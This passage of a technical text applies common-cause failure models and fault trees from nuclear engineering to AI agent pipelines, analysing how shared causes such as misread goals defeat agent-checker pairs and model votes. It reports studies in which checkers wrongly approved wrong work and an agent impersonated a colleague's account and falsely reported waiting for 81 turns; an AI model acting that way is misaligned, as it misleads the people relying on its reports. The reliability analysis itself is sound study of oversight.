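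These ranges can also understate the worst cases. In the regulator's analysis of the Salem breakers, the second breaker had a 0.19 chance of failing once the first had failed, which corresponds to a β of about 19%, nearly twice the highest value the checklist can give. The checklist assumes that engineers have already tried to keep the equipment separate, which is not true of several copies of one language model. Researchers have begun to estimate beta factors for AI reviewers, but agent developers have no failure database like the nuclear one, so any value of β for an agent's steps is currently an assumption.

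### Shared causes that spare some parts

The beta-factor model cannot represent a shared cause that disables only two of four pumps. Rausand lists this as its main limitation. In the US records that Ma and colleagues tabulate for 1997 to 2020, only 69 of the 405 common-cause events were complete failures of the group.

The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, drops the restriction. For a group of *m* parts, it sorts failure events by how many parts failed. If *nₖ* events involved exactly *k* parts, then

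αₖ = *nₖ* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *nₘ*).

In an invented set of 100 failure events in groups of three sensors, one sensor failed in 95 events, two failed in four events, and all three failed in one. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Converting them to probabilities requires the total number of sensor failures, which is 95 + 8 + 3 = 106. If each sensor fails 1% of the time, its chance of failing alone is 95/106 of that 1%, or 0.00896. The chance that a given pair fails together without the third is 0.00038, and the chance that one cause disables all three is 0.00028.

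Eleven of the 106 sensor failures had a shared cause, so the beta-factor model would describe the same records with a β of 0.104. The predictions differ considerably:

| Three sensors, each failing 1% of the time | Independence | Beta factor | Alpha factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set that fails when two sensors fail | 0.00030 | 0.00128 | 0.00166 |
| Set that fails only when all three fail | 0.000001 | 0.00104 | 0.00029 |

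This is because the beta-factor model has to count the 11 shared sensor failures as triple failures, which makes 3.67 events. Only one event in the invented records disabled all three sensors, so the model overstates the danger to a set that needs only one working sensor. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report the same bias in practice, with the model predicting lower reliability for highly redundant systems than plants have experienced. But five events in the records disabled at least two sensors, so the model understates the danger to a set that needs two working sensors. An engineer therefore can't assume that the model errs on the safe side.

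The multiple Greek letter model, from 1983, uses conditional probabilities to express the same information. Given that a sensor has failed, β is the chance that the cause also disabled at least one other, here 11/106. Given that it did, γ is the chance that the cause also disabled a third sensor, here 3/11, or 0.27. Larger groups need more letters. The beta-factor model is the special case in which γ and all later letters equal 1. According to Ma and colleagues, risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants mostly use either alpha factors or Greek letters.

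The binomial failure rate model describes how a shared cause acts, whereas the previous two models only summarise counts. It treats the cause as a series of shocks that strike the whole group. A lethal shock disables every part. In a nonlethal shock, each part fails independently with probability *r*, so the chance that exactly *k* of *m* parts fail follows the binomial formula. With three parts and *r* = 0.3, a nonlethal shock disables all three 2.7% of the time, two 18.9%, one 44.1% and none 34.3%.

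Counting can therefore miss many shared causes. In this example, 44% of the shocks cause a single part to fail, which looks like an independent failure, and another 34% cause no failures. Rausand notes that analysts disagree about whether to call such shocks common-cause failures. Similarly, if a user's complaint is ambiguous, an agent may go wrong at one step that depends on the ambiguous phrase and get the rest right, and a developer who reads the log would probably attribute the error to carelessness.

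### A separate factor for each cause

When one pump fails, the pump next to it is much more likely to fail too if the cause was mud in the intake pipe than if it was a burnt-out motor. Ordinary alpha factors average over all such causes. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh proposed giving each cause its own factor and a weight for how often it occurs.

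Their worked example uses invented data on pumps. Errors in the installation procedure account for 15% of failure events and disable a second pump in 0.7% of cases. Maintenance accounts for 35% of events and disables a second pump in 3% of cases, and the environment accounts for 50% and disables a second pump in 5.7%. Two pumps that share all three influences have a combined factor of 0.15 × 0.007 + 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.057, or about 0.04. If the pumps share only the maintenance team and the room, the factor is 0.039. If they share only the installation procedure, it is 0.001. Giving the pumps separate maintenance teams and rooms therefore lowers the factor far more than giving them different installation procedures.

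The regulator became interested because it has to judge how much worse a real failure could have been. If one pump failed because of bad maintenance, the risk to its neighbour should depend on how maintenance errors spread, not on earthquakes or design flaws. For the motor-driven pumps whose overall alpha factor is 0.0107, Ma and colleagues give cause-specific values of 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for the environment. All three exceed the overall figure because the remaining failures, chiefly those that start inside a single pump, spread much less.

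Two assessments from 2026 are nevertheless cautious about using these numbers. Ma and colleagues prefer estimates broken down by component type to estimates broken down by cause, partly because the cause-specific ones pool records from dissimilar equipment. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, go further and question whether a failure has a single cause. In their example, taken from the regulator's own guidance, a pump fails in a room made humid by a steam leak, after maintenance staff failed to seal its control cabinet. The database accepts only one cause, so whoever codes the event has to choose between the environment and human error.

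Wishart and colleagues also found contradictory records. For one event, the cause is listed as staff not following a procedure in the common-cause record, but as the procedure itself in the records of the individual failures. Wishart and colleagues would treat about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates as undetermined because they are so uncertain. They would also exclude extreme environmental stress from these models, even though its factor for a pair is 0.219, against 0.0205 for all causes together. Such failures follow from an identifiable event, such as debris blocking the water intake, which analysts can model directly.

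Suppose that 90% of an AI agent's wrong steps are isolated slips and 10% come from misread goals that spoil the whole run. The overall β is then 0.1, but this average over mixed causes describes neither kind of error well. If a developer finds a wrong step and can tell that it was a typing slip, the other steps are probably fine, but if the agent was working towards the wrong monthly summary, they are almost certainly wrong too.

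### The model applied to 20 steps

Engineers have already applied dependence models to successive actions. An NRC report on human error covers a person performing several actions in a row, such as servicing one component after another, where the damage depends on when the errors begin. One model in the report is conservative and requires no data on dependent failures. Another raises the probability of each further error above its independent value by a set amount.

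The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, which Fleming helped write, states that analysts generally do not apply the beta factor or its successors to cascades. In the bug fix, the model therefore suits the misread complaint but not the mistyped file name.

Let *p* be the marginal failure probability of a step, and let a shared cause spoil every step of the run with probability

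*c* = β*p*.

When the shared cause is absent, each step can still go wrong independently, with probability *q*. A step is right only if it escapes both dangers, so 1 − *p* = (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*), which gives

*q* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For rare failures this is almost the same as the engineers' (1 − β)*p*, but it keeps the total error rate at exactly *p*. The run succeeds if the shared cause is absent and none of the *n* steps goes wrong independently:

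P(run succeeds) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 20, four values of β give the following results:

| β | Shared cause spoils the run (*c*) | Independent error at each step (*q*) | Run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0452 | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.0256 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.950 |

These error rates and this β are illustrative, and nobody has observed an agent with them. The answer can vary this much even though 5% of steps are wrong in every row, an average of one per run.

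A β in the usual engineering range hardly changes a chain's success rate. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 improves the rate by less than four percentage points, although the same increase made the pair of pumps eleven times as likely to fail. A chain can be much more reliable than the product rule predicts only if shared causes account for a large part of the wrong steps.

In the row for β = 0.5, the shared cause accounts for a much larger share of wrong steps than of failed runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 420 fail, and the shared cause is present in only 25 of them. All 20 steps are wrong in those 25 runs, so they contain about half of all the wrong steps. A developer who picks failed runs at random would find the shared cause in 6% of them and might think it unimportant, while one who picks wrong steps at random would find it behind half of them. The 6% figure is the better guide for a developer who wants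 more runs to succeed.

### What removing the shared cause does

Success rises with β in the table, but this doesn't mean that misread goals help an agent. Rausand describes the same oddity in the engineering version. The model holds the total failure rate fixed, so when an engineer lowers β to represent a better defence against shared causes, the formula raises the rate of independent failures to make up the difference. He points out that users can correct for this but often forget to.

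Suppose β is 0.5 and the developers of the bug-fixing agent prevent every misreading. The independent error rate would stay at 2.56% per step, so the total error rate would fall from 5% to 2.56%, and success would rise from 58% to 0.9744²⁰, or about 59.5%. Setting β to 0 in the table would instead predict a fall to 36%, because the table keeps the total error rate at 5%. A variant called the C-factor model avoids this mistake by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so that removing a shared cause lowers the total.

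Preventing every misreading would raise the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, because nearly all the failed runs contain independent errors. Halving the independent errors instead would raise it to about 75%.

### A misunderstanding that spoils only some steps

The calculation also keeps the original model's all-or-nothing assumption. A misunderstanding might instead act like a nonlethal shock, making each step more likely to fail without ruining them all. In the bug fix, an agent that has misunderstood what counts as a late order could still open the right files and run the tests correctly.

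To see the effect, keep the 5% error rate and let misunderstandings cause half of the wrong steps, as in the row for β = 0.5, but vary how many steps each one spoils:

| Runs with a misunderstanding | Chance that it spoils a given step | Run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100% | 0.580 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.565 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.464 |
| 100% | 2.5% | 0.358 |

The success rate falls from one row to the next because the same number of wrong steps is spread over more runs. In the last row, every run has the same small handicap, so the success rate is the same as if errors were independent. The beta-factor model therefore gives the highest success rate possible when misunderstandings cause half of the errors. If a developer knows only that half of an agent's wrong steps come from misunderstandings, the true success rate for a 20-step run could be anywhere from 36% to the model's 58%.

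### When longer tasks offer more chances to misread

The number of steps, *n*, does not appear in *c* = β*p*, so the formula assumes that a shared cause is no more likely to affect a run of 200 steps than a run of 20. If shared causes account for all the errors, the model gives a success rate of 95% for a run of any length.

In a power plant, the assumption is usually harmless. Groups are small, and a flood doesn't become more likely because a room contains four pumps instead of two. Rausand includes it among these models' standard symmetry assumptions: removing some parts from a group doesn't change the failure probabilities of the others. An agent's run is different because a longer task usually has more requirements, any of which the agent can misread.

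Suppose the shop's developers ask for a repair to the monthly summary and then, in the same task, for four more changes, each with its own description and about 20 steps of work. Let the agent misread each description 5% of the time, independently of the others, and let it make no other mistakes. If the task fails whenever the agent has misread any description, the success rate for five changes is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The table compares this with the fixed shared cause and with independent steps:

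| Steps | Independent steps | One chance to misread per run | One chance to misread per 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 40 | 0.129 | 0.950 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.950 | 0.774 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.950 | 0.599 |

In the last column, reliability still falls by a constant factor as the run gets longer, as the product rule predicts, but the factor applies once per description instead of once per step. A run of 400 steps with 20 descriptions would succeed 36% of the time, the same as a run of 20 independent steps. The shared cause slows the decline by a factor of 20.

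The number of steps is then a poor measure of a task's risk. Renaming a variable in 100 files may take hundreds of steps but give the agent only one chance to misunderstand. If a 20-step task has five subtle requirements and the agent misreads each one 5% of the time, the agent would succeed only 77% of the time, even without slips. The beta-factor calculation with a fixed *c* suits the renaming task but would be far too optimistic for a project that gains requirements as it grows.

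The effect of this assumption also depends on the rate of independent errors. At β = 0.5, a 20-step run has a 2.5% chance of a misreading, and each step has a 2.56% chance of an independent error. Over 100 steps, the success rate is 7.3% if *c* is fixed and 6.6% if the chance to misread recurs every 20 steps. The difference is small because independent errors spoil most of the runs in either case. As independent errors become rarer, the change in reliability with length comes to depend almost entirely on the number of chances to misread.

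A growing chance of misreading also changes β itself. In the same example, the chance that a 100-step run contains a misreading is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 11.9%. If any one misreading spoils the whole run, because each change builds on the others, a step's marginal error rate rises from 5% to 14% and β rises from 0.5 to 0.84, even though the agent is no worse at reading than before. A β estimated on short tasks would therefore not transfer to long ones here. O'Connor and Mosleh list the assumption that such ratios transfer between settings among the limitations of this family of models.

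Recorded runs could show which version fits a given agent, but comparing success rates is a weak test. With β = 0.5, both versions give 58.0% at 20 steps by construction. At 40 steps, a fixed *c* gives 34.5%, and a chance of misreading that grows with run length gives 33.6%. Detecting that difference would take a very large number of runs.

The hazard rate separates them much more clearly. If the agent can misread only at the start, the hazard is 5% at step 1 and drops to 2.6% at step 2, because every run that is still error-free has escaped the misreading. If the agent can begin to misread at any step, with equal probability, and the misreading spoils that step and all later ones, the hazard is about 2.7% throughout. In 1,000 runs, there would be about 50 errors at step 1 in the first case and about 27 in the second. The test works only if the grader marks a step as wrong as soon as it serves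 the wrong goal. An agent that has misread the complaint may begin with a search that makes sense under either reading, and the first visible error then comes several steps later.

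## Fault trees with a shared cause

The beta-factor model uses one number to represent all the causes of failure that a group of parts shares. An engineer who knows the shared cause and which parts it could affect can instead include it in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to smaller failures.

Bell Labs introduced fault tree analysis in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. The nuclear industry adopted the method, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote its classic text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), for the NRC. NASA took longer to adopt it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of success that NASA gave up numerical risk analysis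 until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### From the top event to the basic events

An analyst starts with the top event, the failure under study, and asks what its *immediate* causes are. Each cause becomes a new event, and the analyst repeats the question. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this the "Think Small" rule and illustrate it with a chain of devices in which D should pass a signal to E. If no signal reaches E, the immediate cause is that D sent none. Either D received a signal and failed to pass it on, or D received nothing. An analyst who went straight to "D received nothing" would leave D's own failure out of the tree.

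Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. An OR gate therefore represents the failure of a series system, and an AND gate represents the failure of a redundant set that needs only one working part. Most fault-tree software also has a voting gate, for cases such as two failures out of three.

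The branches end in basic events, which are failures that the analyst doesn't break down further and must assign probabilities to. The analyst has to judge where to stop. A valve has more than a hundred parts, but hardly anyone has failure data for each of them, and Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than not deep enough. They advise going as deep as the data allow and far enough to expose anything that two branches both depend on.

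### Reducing a tree to minimal cut sets

A computer in Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey has two processing units, and either one is enough to keep it running. (The full example also has memory and a data bus.) Each unit fails if its own processor (C₁ or C₂) or the shared power supply (P) fails, so P appears under both units in the fault tree.

Analysts write a tree as algebra, with a plus sign for OR and multiplication for AND. Both units fail if

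(C₁ + P)(C₂ + P) = C₁C₂ + C₁P + PC₂ + PP.

Two rules simplify the right-hand side. An event combined with itself is just that event, so PP becomes P. And if P alone is enough for the failure, then "C₁ and P" adds nothing, so the terms C₁P and PC₂ disappear. This leaves

C₁C₂ + P.

Each remaining term is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that together make the system fail. This computer has two, the failure of both processors and the failure of the power supply alone. The reduction shows that the power supply is a single point of failure in a system that looked redundant.

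Suppose each of the three parts fails independently 10% of the time. The quickest estimate is the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the minimal cut sets to get 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. The exact answer is 0.109, because the sum double-counts the cases in which both cut sets occur. This double-counting means the approximation never underestimates the failure probability. The error is small when failures are rare but grows as they become more common. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 1, whereas the true failure probability is 0.65.

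AI agents often fail too frequently for the shortcut to be accurate, but many programs can calculate the probability exactly with a binary decision diagram. The diagram takes one basic event at a time and splits the calculation into the case where it occurs and the case where it doesn't. These cases never overlap, so their probabilities can be added without error. In the computer example, P occurs 10% of the time and always makes the computer fail. In the other 90%, the computer fails only if both processors fail, so the total probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

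Calculating each branch's failure probability separately and then multiplying produces a much larger error, because it treats the one shared power supply as two independent ones. Each processing unit fails with probability 0.19, and 0.19² is 0.036, about a third of the true value.

If an analyst enters one event under two names, the software treats it as two events and reports a single failure as a double one. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend choosing a naming scheme before drawing the tree, because renaming events afterwards is laborious and tends to introduce errors.

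### Naming the cause or leaving it unnamed

The power supply is an example of explicit treatment, in which the shared cause appears in the tree as a named event with its own probability. Implicit treatment instead adds an unnamed event for any other causes the parts might share and calculates its probability with a formula such as the beta-factor model.

Rausand and Lundteigen draw both versions for two pressure sensors that fail to detect high pressure. In the explicit tree, the sensors fail together because solids have plugged the pipe that feeds them both, or because somebody miscalibrated them. The implicit tree has one event, "common-cause failure", in place of these two. For parts A₁, A₂ and A₃ with an unnamed shared cause C, the algebra is the same as for the power supply:

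(A₁ + C)(A₂ + C)(A₃ + C) = A₁A₂A₃ + C.

Engineers choose between explicit and implicit models mainly by what they know about the causes. Zio (2025), a risk analyst at the Politecnico di Milano, uses implicit models only for multiple failures that have no clear root cause to put in the tree. Rausand and Lundteigen add that explicit treatment makes sense when there are data for the specific cause. They list human errors, power or cooling failures, shared equipment and floods as typical candidates, and use an implicit event for the remaining causes.

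A fault tree can include both named and unnamed shared-cause events, as long as the analyst does not count a cause twice. If the failure records behind a beta factor include miscalibrations, and miscalibration also has its own event in the tree, the analyst should lower the beta factor to exclude them. Leaving out the unnamed event is usually worse than double counting, because the analyst is then treating redundant parts as independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues regard any failure probability near one in a billion as fictitious, a sign that the analyst has missed more likely ways to fail.

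Analysts can usually include a human error, such as a maintenance mistake, in the failure rate of the equipment it affects. But Stamatelatos and colleagues always give an error its own event, with the same name wherever it appears, if it can disable two or more components. A misread goal that can mislead both an agent and its reviewer fits that description well.

It fits another of their rules less well. They advise against modelling errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because the possible wrong actions are almost endless. There are also endless ways to misread a request. A single event called "misread goal" covers them all without listing them, and its probability has to come from counting misreadings of every sort in recorded runs.

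### An agent and its checker

Suppose the shop's developers add a second agent that reads the customer's complaint, reviews the proposed fix and either accepts or rejects it. The top event is that the checker accepts a wrong fix. For this to happen the fix must be wrong *and* the checker must miss the error, so the tree starts with an AND gate:

- **The checker accepts a wrong fix (AND)**
  - The fix is wrong (OR)
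    - G: the complaint misleads its readers about the goal
    - S: the agent lacks a skill that the fix requires
    - E: the agent makes at least one of 20 possible slips
  - The checker misses the error (OR)
    - G: the complaint misleads its readers about the goal
    - M: the checker overlooks the error for reasons of its own

The same G appears in both branches because both agents work from the same ambiguous complaint. M is the chance that the checker passes a wrong fix when it has understood the complaint correctly. This differs from the checker's overall error rate on fixes.

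Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

(G + S + E)(G + M) = GG + GM + SG + SM + EG + EM.

GG is just G, and every other term that contains G is then superfluous. The result is

G + SM + EM.

A missing skill or a slip reaches the customer only if the checker also errs. A misread goal needs no second failure.

The following probabilities are invented. Let G be 0.02, S 0.03, each of the 20 slips 0.005 and M 0.05, all independent of one another. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 0.095, and the chance of a missing skill or a slip is 0.1225. Splitting on G gives

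P(wrong fix accepted) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1225 × 0.05 ≈ 0.026.

The rare-event approximation is close to the exact probability here. Each slip is a basic event, so EM represents 20 minimal cut sets, and the probabilities of all 22 cut sets sum to 0.02 + 0.0015 + 0.005 = 0.0265.

Developers who test the two agents separately would underestimate how often a wrong fix gets past the checker. They would find that the first agent's fix is wrong 14.0% of the time. To test the checker, they might plant wrong fixes in randomly chosen tasks. It would miss 6.9% of them, because it misses every error in the 2% of tasks with a misleading complaint and 5% of the errors in the rest. Multiplying 0.140 by 0.069 gives 0.0097, little more than a third of the true figure.

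Both measurements are correct, but the agent is more likely to produce a wrong fix when the complaint is misleading. Misleading complaints make up 2% of all tasks but 14% of the tasks the agent gets wrong, and the checker catches none of the errors on them. It therefore misses 18.6% of the agent's errors overall.

In 10,000 runs, the agent would produce about 1,400 wrong fixes, 200 of which involve a misread goal. The checker would accept all 200, but only 60 of the other 1,200. Misread goals would therefore account for about one in seven of the agent's wrong fixes, but 77% of the 260 that the checker accepts.

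This changes which improvement is worth making. The table shows what happens if the developers halve one probability and leave the others alone:

| Change | Fix is wrong | Wrong fix accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.0260 |
| Halve misread goals (G) | 0.131 | 0.0161 |
| Halve missing skills (S) | 0.127 | 0.0253 |
| Halve each slip (E) | 0.096 | 0.0238 |
| Halve the checker's own errors (M) | 0.140 | 0.0230 |

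Halving the slips lowers the agent's own error rate the most, so a developer who tracked only that rate would start there. But this would hardly reduce the number of wrong fixes that reach the shop's customers. Clearer complaints, or an agent that asks what the customer meant, would prevent far more of them. Even a checker that made no errors of its own would still accept wrong fixes in 2% of all runs.

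The total would still be 0.026 if the shared cause were unnamed but had the same probability of 0.02. But the developers would have no reason to look at the complaints, and they would need another way to estimate the 0.02. The shared cause accounts for 29% of the checker's misses, a beta factor well above the usual engineering range. If they used a beta factor of 10% from that range for the checker's misses and kept both agents' overall failure rates the same, the total would be about 0.015.

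The explicit tree's accuracy still depends on the choice of events, though. This tree assumes that every complaint that misleads the agent also misleads the checker. If only half of them mislead the checker, G splits into two events with a probability of 0.01 each. The event that misleads both stays in both branches, while the event that misleads only the agent appears just under "the fix is wrong". The chance of accepting a wrong fix then drops to about 0.0165.

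The tree also assumes that the checker has every skill the agent lacks, which is doubtful if both run on the same model. If the checker lacks the same skills, S belongs in both branches too, and the minimal cut sets become G, S and EM. The chance of accepting a wrong fix then doubles to about 0.054. No program could find this mistake from the tree alone. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that experts have to check the cut sets for several events that something outside the tree could cause together.

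An agent that has misread the complaint could make a second error that happens to make the monthly summary correct. Fault tree analysts ignore this possibility under what Stamatelatos and colleagues call the "No Miracles" rule, which forbids counting on one unexpected failure to stop another. The rule does not cover deliberate recovery, but a simple tree like this one omits that too, along with the order in which events happen.

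### Three models reading chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this kind of analysis to the recorded outputs of real models. They studied a pipeline that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency website, captures the page as images and has a vision model list the hazard statements on it. They asked whether a majority vote of three models reading the page would be more reliable than one model.

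They used saved pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and gave each page ten times to each of three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. An answer counted as correct only if its list of hazards matched the agency's exactly. They excluded three of the 270 calls because server errors had cut them off.

The vote fails if the voting step goes wrong or if at least two of the three models fail. In a fault tree, this is an OR gate with two inputs: a basic event for the voting error and a two-out-of-three gate for the models. Tunctürk and colleagues evaluated the tree as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. A fault tree is the special case in which the tables for the gates contain only zeros and ones. Other probabilities in these tables make it easy to represent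 a gate that sometimes fails.

The fault tree includes an implicit shared cause that makes all three models fail at once. Its probability is a fraction of the strongest model's failure probability, because a cause that disables all three cannot occur more often than the strongest model fails. The usual beta factor assumes parts with equal failure rates, so the choice of model would not matter, but these models' failure rates were far from equal.

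The estimates are ranges because they depend on the starting assumptions of the statistical analysis, and Tunctürk and colleagues tried 32 sets of assumptions. The overall figures use an assumed, unmeasured value of 80% for the share of substances in actual use that have two or more hazard statements.

| | Failures, one hazard listed | Failures, several listed | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
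| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822–0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390–0.3769 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 0.0357–0.0620 |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120–0.0499 |

The vote did much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone, which never failed. In the calculation, nearly all of the vote's failures come from the two weaker models failing together and outvoting the strongest. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that developers should compare a vote with the best single model available, not the average one.

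The calculated rows assume no shared cause and a voting step that fails once in 1,000 uses. The next table shows how the result changes with these two assumptions:

| Voting step fails | No shared cause | All of the best model's failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0347–0.0611 | 0.0349–0.0714 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.0359–0.0723 |
| 1% | 0.0443–0.0705 | 0.0446–0.0807 |
| 5% | 0.0830–0.1080 | 0.0832–0.1178 |
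| 10% | 0.1312–0.1550 | 0.1314–0.1642 |

A voting step that fails 5% of the time removes most of the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model, and one that fails 10% of the time makes the vote worse than Gemini alone. Adding more models can't compensate for this, because the voting step's failure is a minimal cut set by itself.

The shared cause seems to matter much less, partly because it is defined as one that defeats all three models. The best model rarely fails, so such a cause must be rare. The calculation leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker models, although two failures are enough to lose the vote. On pages with several hazards, Gemini failed in about 10% of runs. If failures were independent, Qwen would also fail in fewer than half of those, so both would fail in about 4% of runs on these pages. If the same pages defeated both models, the figure would be 10%, a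 bigger change than any shared cause in the table produces.

Assuming independence, Tunctürk and colleagues expected both weaker models to fail in about three of the recorded runs, but found no such runs. This is why the vote's recorded results look better than the calculated ones. The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the models fail on different pages, because all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all 30 of Qwen's came from three others. Only seven substances list several hazards, so the chance of seeing no overlap by luck alone is four in seven.

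The vote masked 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the remaining case, a server error had removed Gemini's answer on acetone, and the pipeline then required the other two models to agree. Qwen left out a hazard, so the voted answer omitted it too. The fallback had created a minimal cut set that was missing from the fault tree, consisting of one lost call and one omission.

The ranges in the table were calculated as if every call were independent evidence, but ten readings of the same page are nearly the same test repeated. Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the nine substances counted once. The range for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.004 and 0.335, and the range for the vote's calculated estimate widened to between 0.048 and 0.407. Nine substances are too few to establish whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

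The experiment used saved pages, which also removed the most obvious shared cause. In the full pipeline, one agent finds the page and another captures it, and if either gets it wrong, all three readers see the same wrong images. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) groups agents by the evidence they depend on for this reason, so even different models belong to one "fault domain" if they rely on the same corrupted search index or faulty tool. A tree for the whole hazard pipeline would need a basic event for "wrong page captured", which, like the misread complaint, would be a minimal cut set on its own.

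## Misread goals and early mistakes in recorded runs

A fault tree needs a probability for the event "misread goal", and that probability has to come from recorded runs. The probability is hard to estimate because a misread goal and an early slip can leave similar logs, with one error near the start and many wrong steps after it.

### How one error spoils many steps

A misread goal, such as the belief that late orders belong in the next month's summary, is a common cause because it affects every step directly. The mistyped file name in the agent's notes is an early slip that starts a cascade, spoiling only the later steps that use the name.

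Suppose a second program checks whether each step makes sense given the agent's plan and the results so far. It misses the misreading every time. The agent finds the code that assigns orders to months, changes it, and writes a passing test that puts late orders in the next month. Each step is correct for the wrong goal, so the log contains no contradiction. To find the error, the checker has to go back to the complaint, and if the complaint is ambiguous, the checker may misread it too. The mistyped name does leave a contradiction, because the note differs from the directory listing and the file opened at step 9 lacks the code the agent expected. A check that compares each result with its source can catch it.

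*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that left out the filter for deleted records when it built an intermediate table, which every later analysis then reused. This kind of cascade is harder to catch because the later queries may all be correct in themselves, so the best chance to catch the error is when the agent builds the table. In one of the paper's examples of a misread instruction, an agent told to change the permissions on all files "except those of mine" changed them on every file.

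Checks missed wrong goals in some recorded runs. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 10 of them, the error began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents answered the wrong question. In eight of those 10 runs, the model also recorded a check that wrongly approved the work.

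A checker that sees only the agent's own history would lack the evidence it needs for many errors. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked human annotators to find the decisive error in each of 486 failed runs, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. In customer-service tasks, 52% of these errors contradicted the task instructions and 46% contradicted something earlier in the run. In long coding tasks, the figures were 73% and 24%. The share of misread goals must be lower than that of task contradictions, which also include cases where the agent understands the task but ignores one constraint.

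A cascade can also resemble a common cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its false belief that Alex had received the question affected every later step, much as a misread goal would. But this is better described as a cascade, because the agent had understood its task and sending the question to the right person at any point could have ended the wait.

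### What happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In 1,851 runs the agent worked in a computer terminal, in 565 it fixed software bugs and in 102 it analysed biological data. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed itself to something, was wrong on the evidence it had at the time, and moved away from a solution. The annotators agreed substantially, scoring 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

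The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs where a first mistake was identified. In 38.5% of the 1,122 runs, its later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to an AI judge that read the rest of each run.

These averages combine kinds of task with very different recovery rates. After a first mistake, agents recovered in 72% of the software runs but only 19% of the terminal runs, even though the software agents were more likely to overlook the mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback, because a failing test exposes an error that the agent's reasoning missed. In both software and terminal runs, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not. Tests can therefore stop a cascade even when the agent does not recognize its original mistake, but only if they check for what the user wanted.

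Many smaller errors do no lasting damage. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 331 errors besides the decisive ones. The agents later repaired 62% of them, and another 7% were never repaired but had no effect.

In another 588 runs (43% of all failures), the agent failed but the annotators could not identify a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that built up gradually over several weak decisions. But a misread goal could also produce such runs. If the request was ambiguous, each step might be reasonable given the evidence the agent had, and annotators who followed the definition would mark none of them wrong. They would also find no mistake if a grading test rejected correct work, and the labels do not distinguish between these explanations.

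Automated checkers have trouble finding the first mistake in a failed run, even when there is a clear one. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to name the step where it happened. The best result was the correct step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs, although the models were often within three steps. A step-by-step check can in principle catch the start of a cascade, but a general-purpose model reading the whole log usually doesn't.

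### Why wrong steps follow wrong steps

In the software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a right one in the software runs, and about 11 times as likely in the terminal runs.

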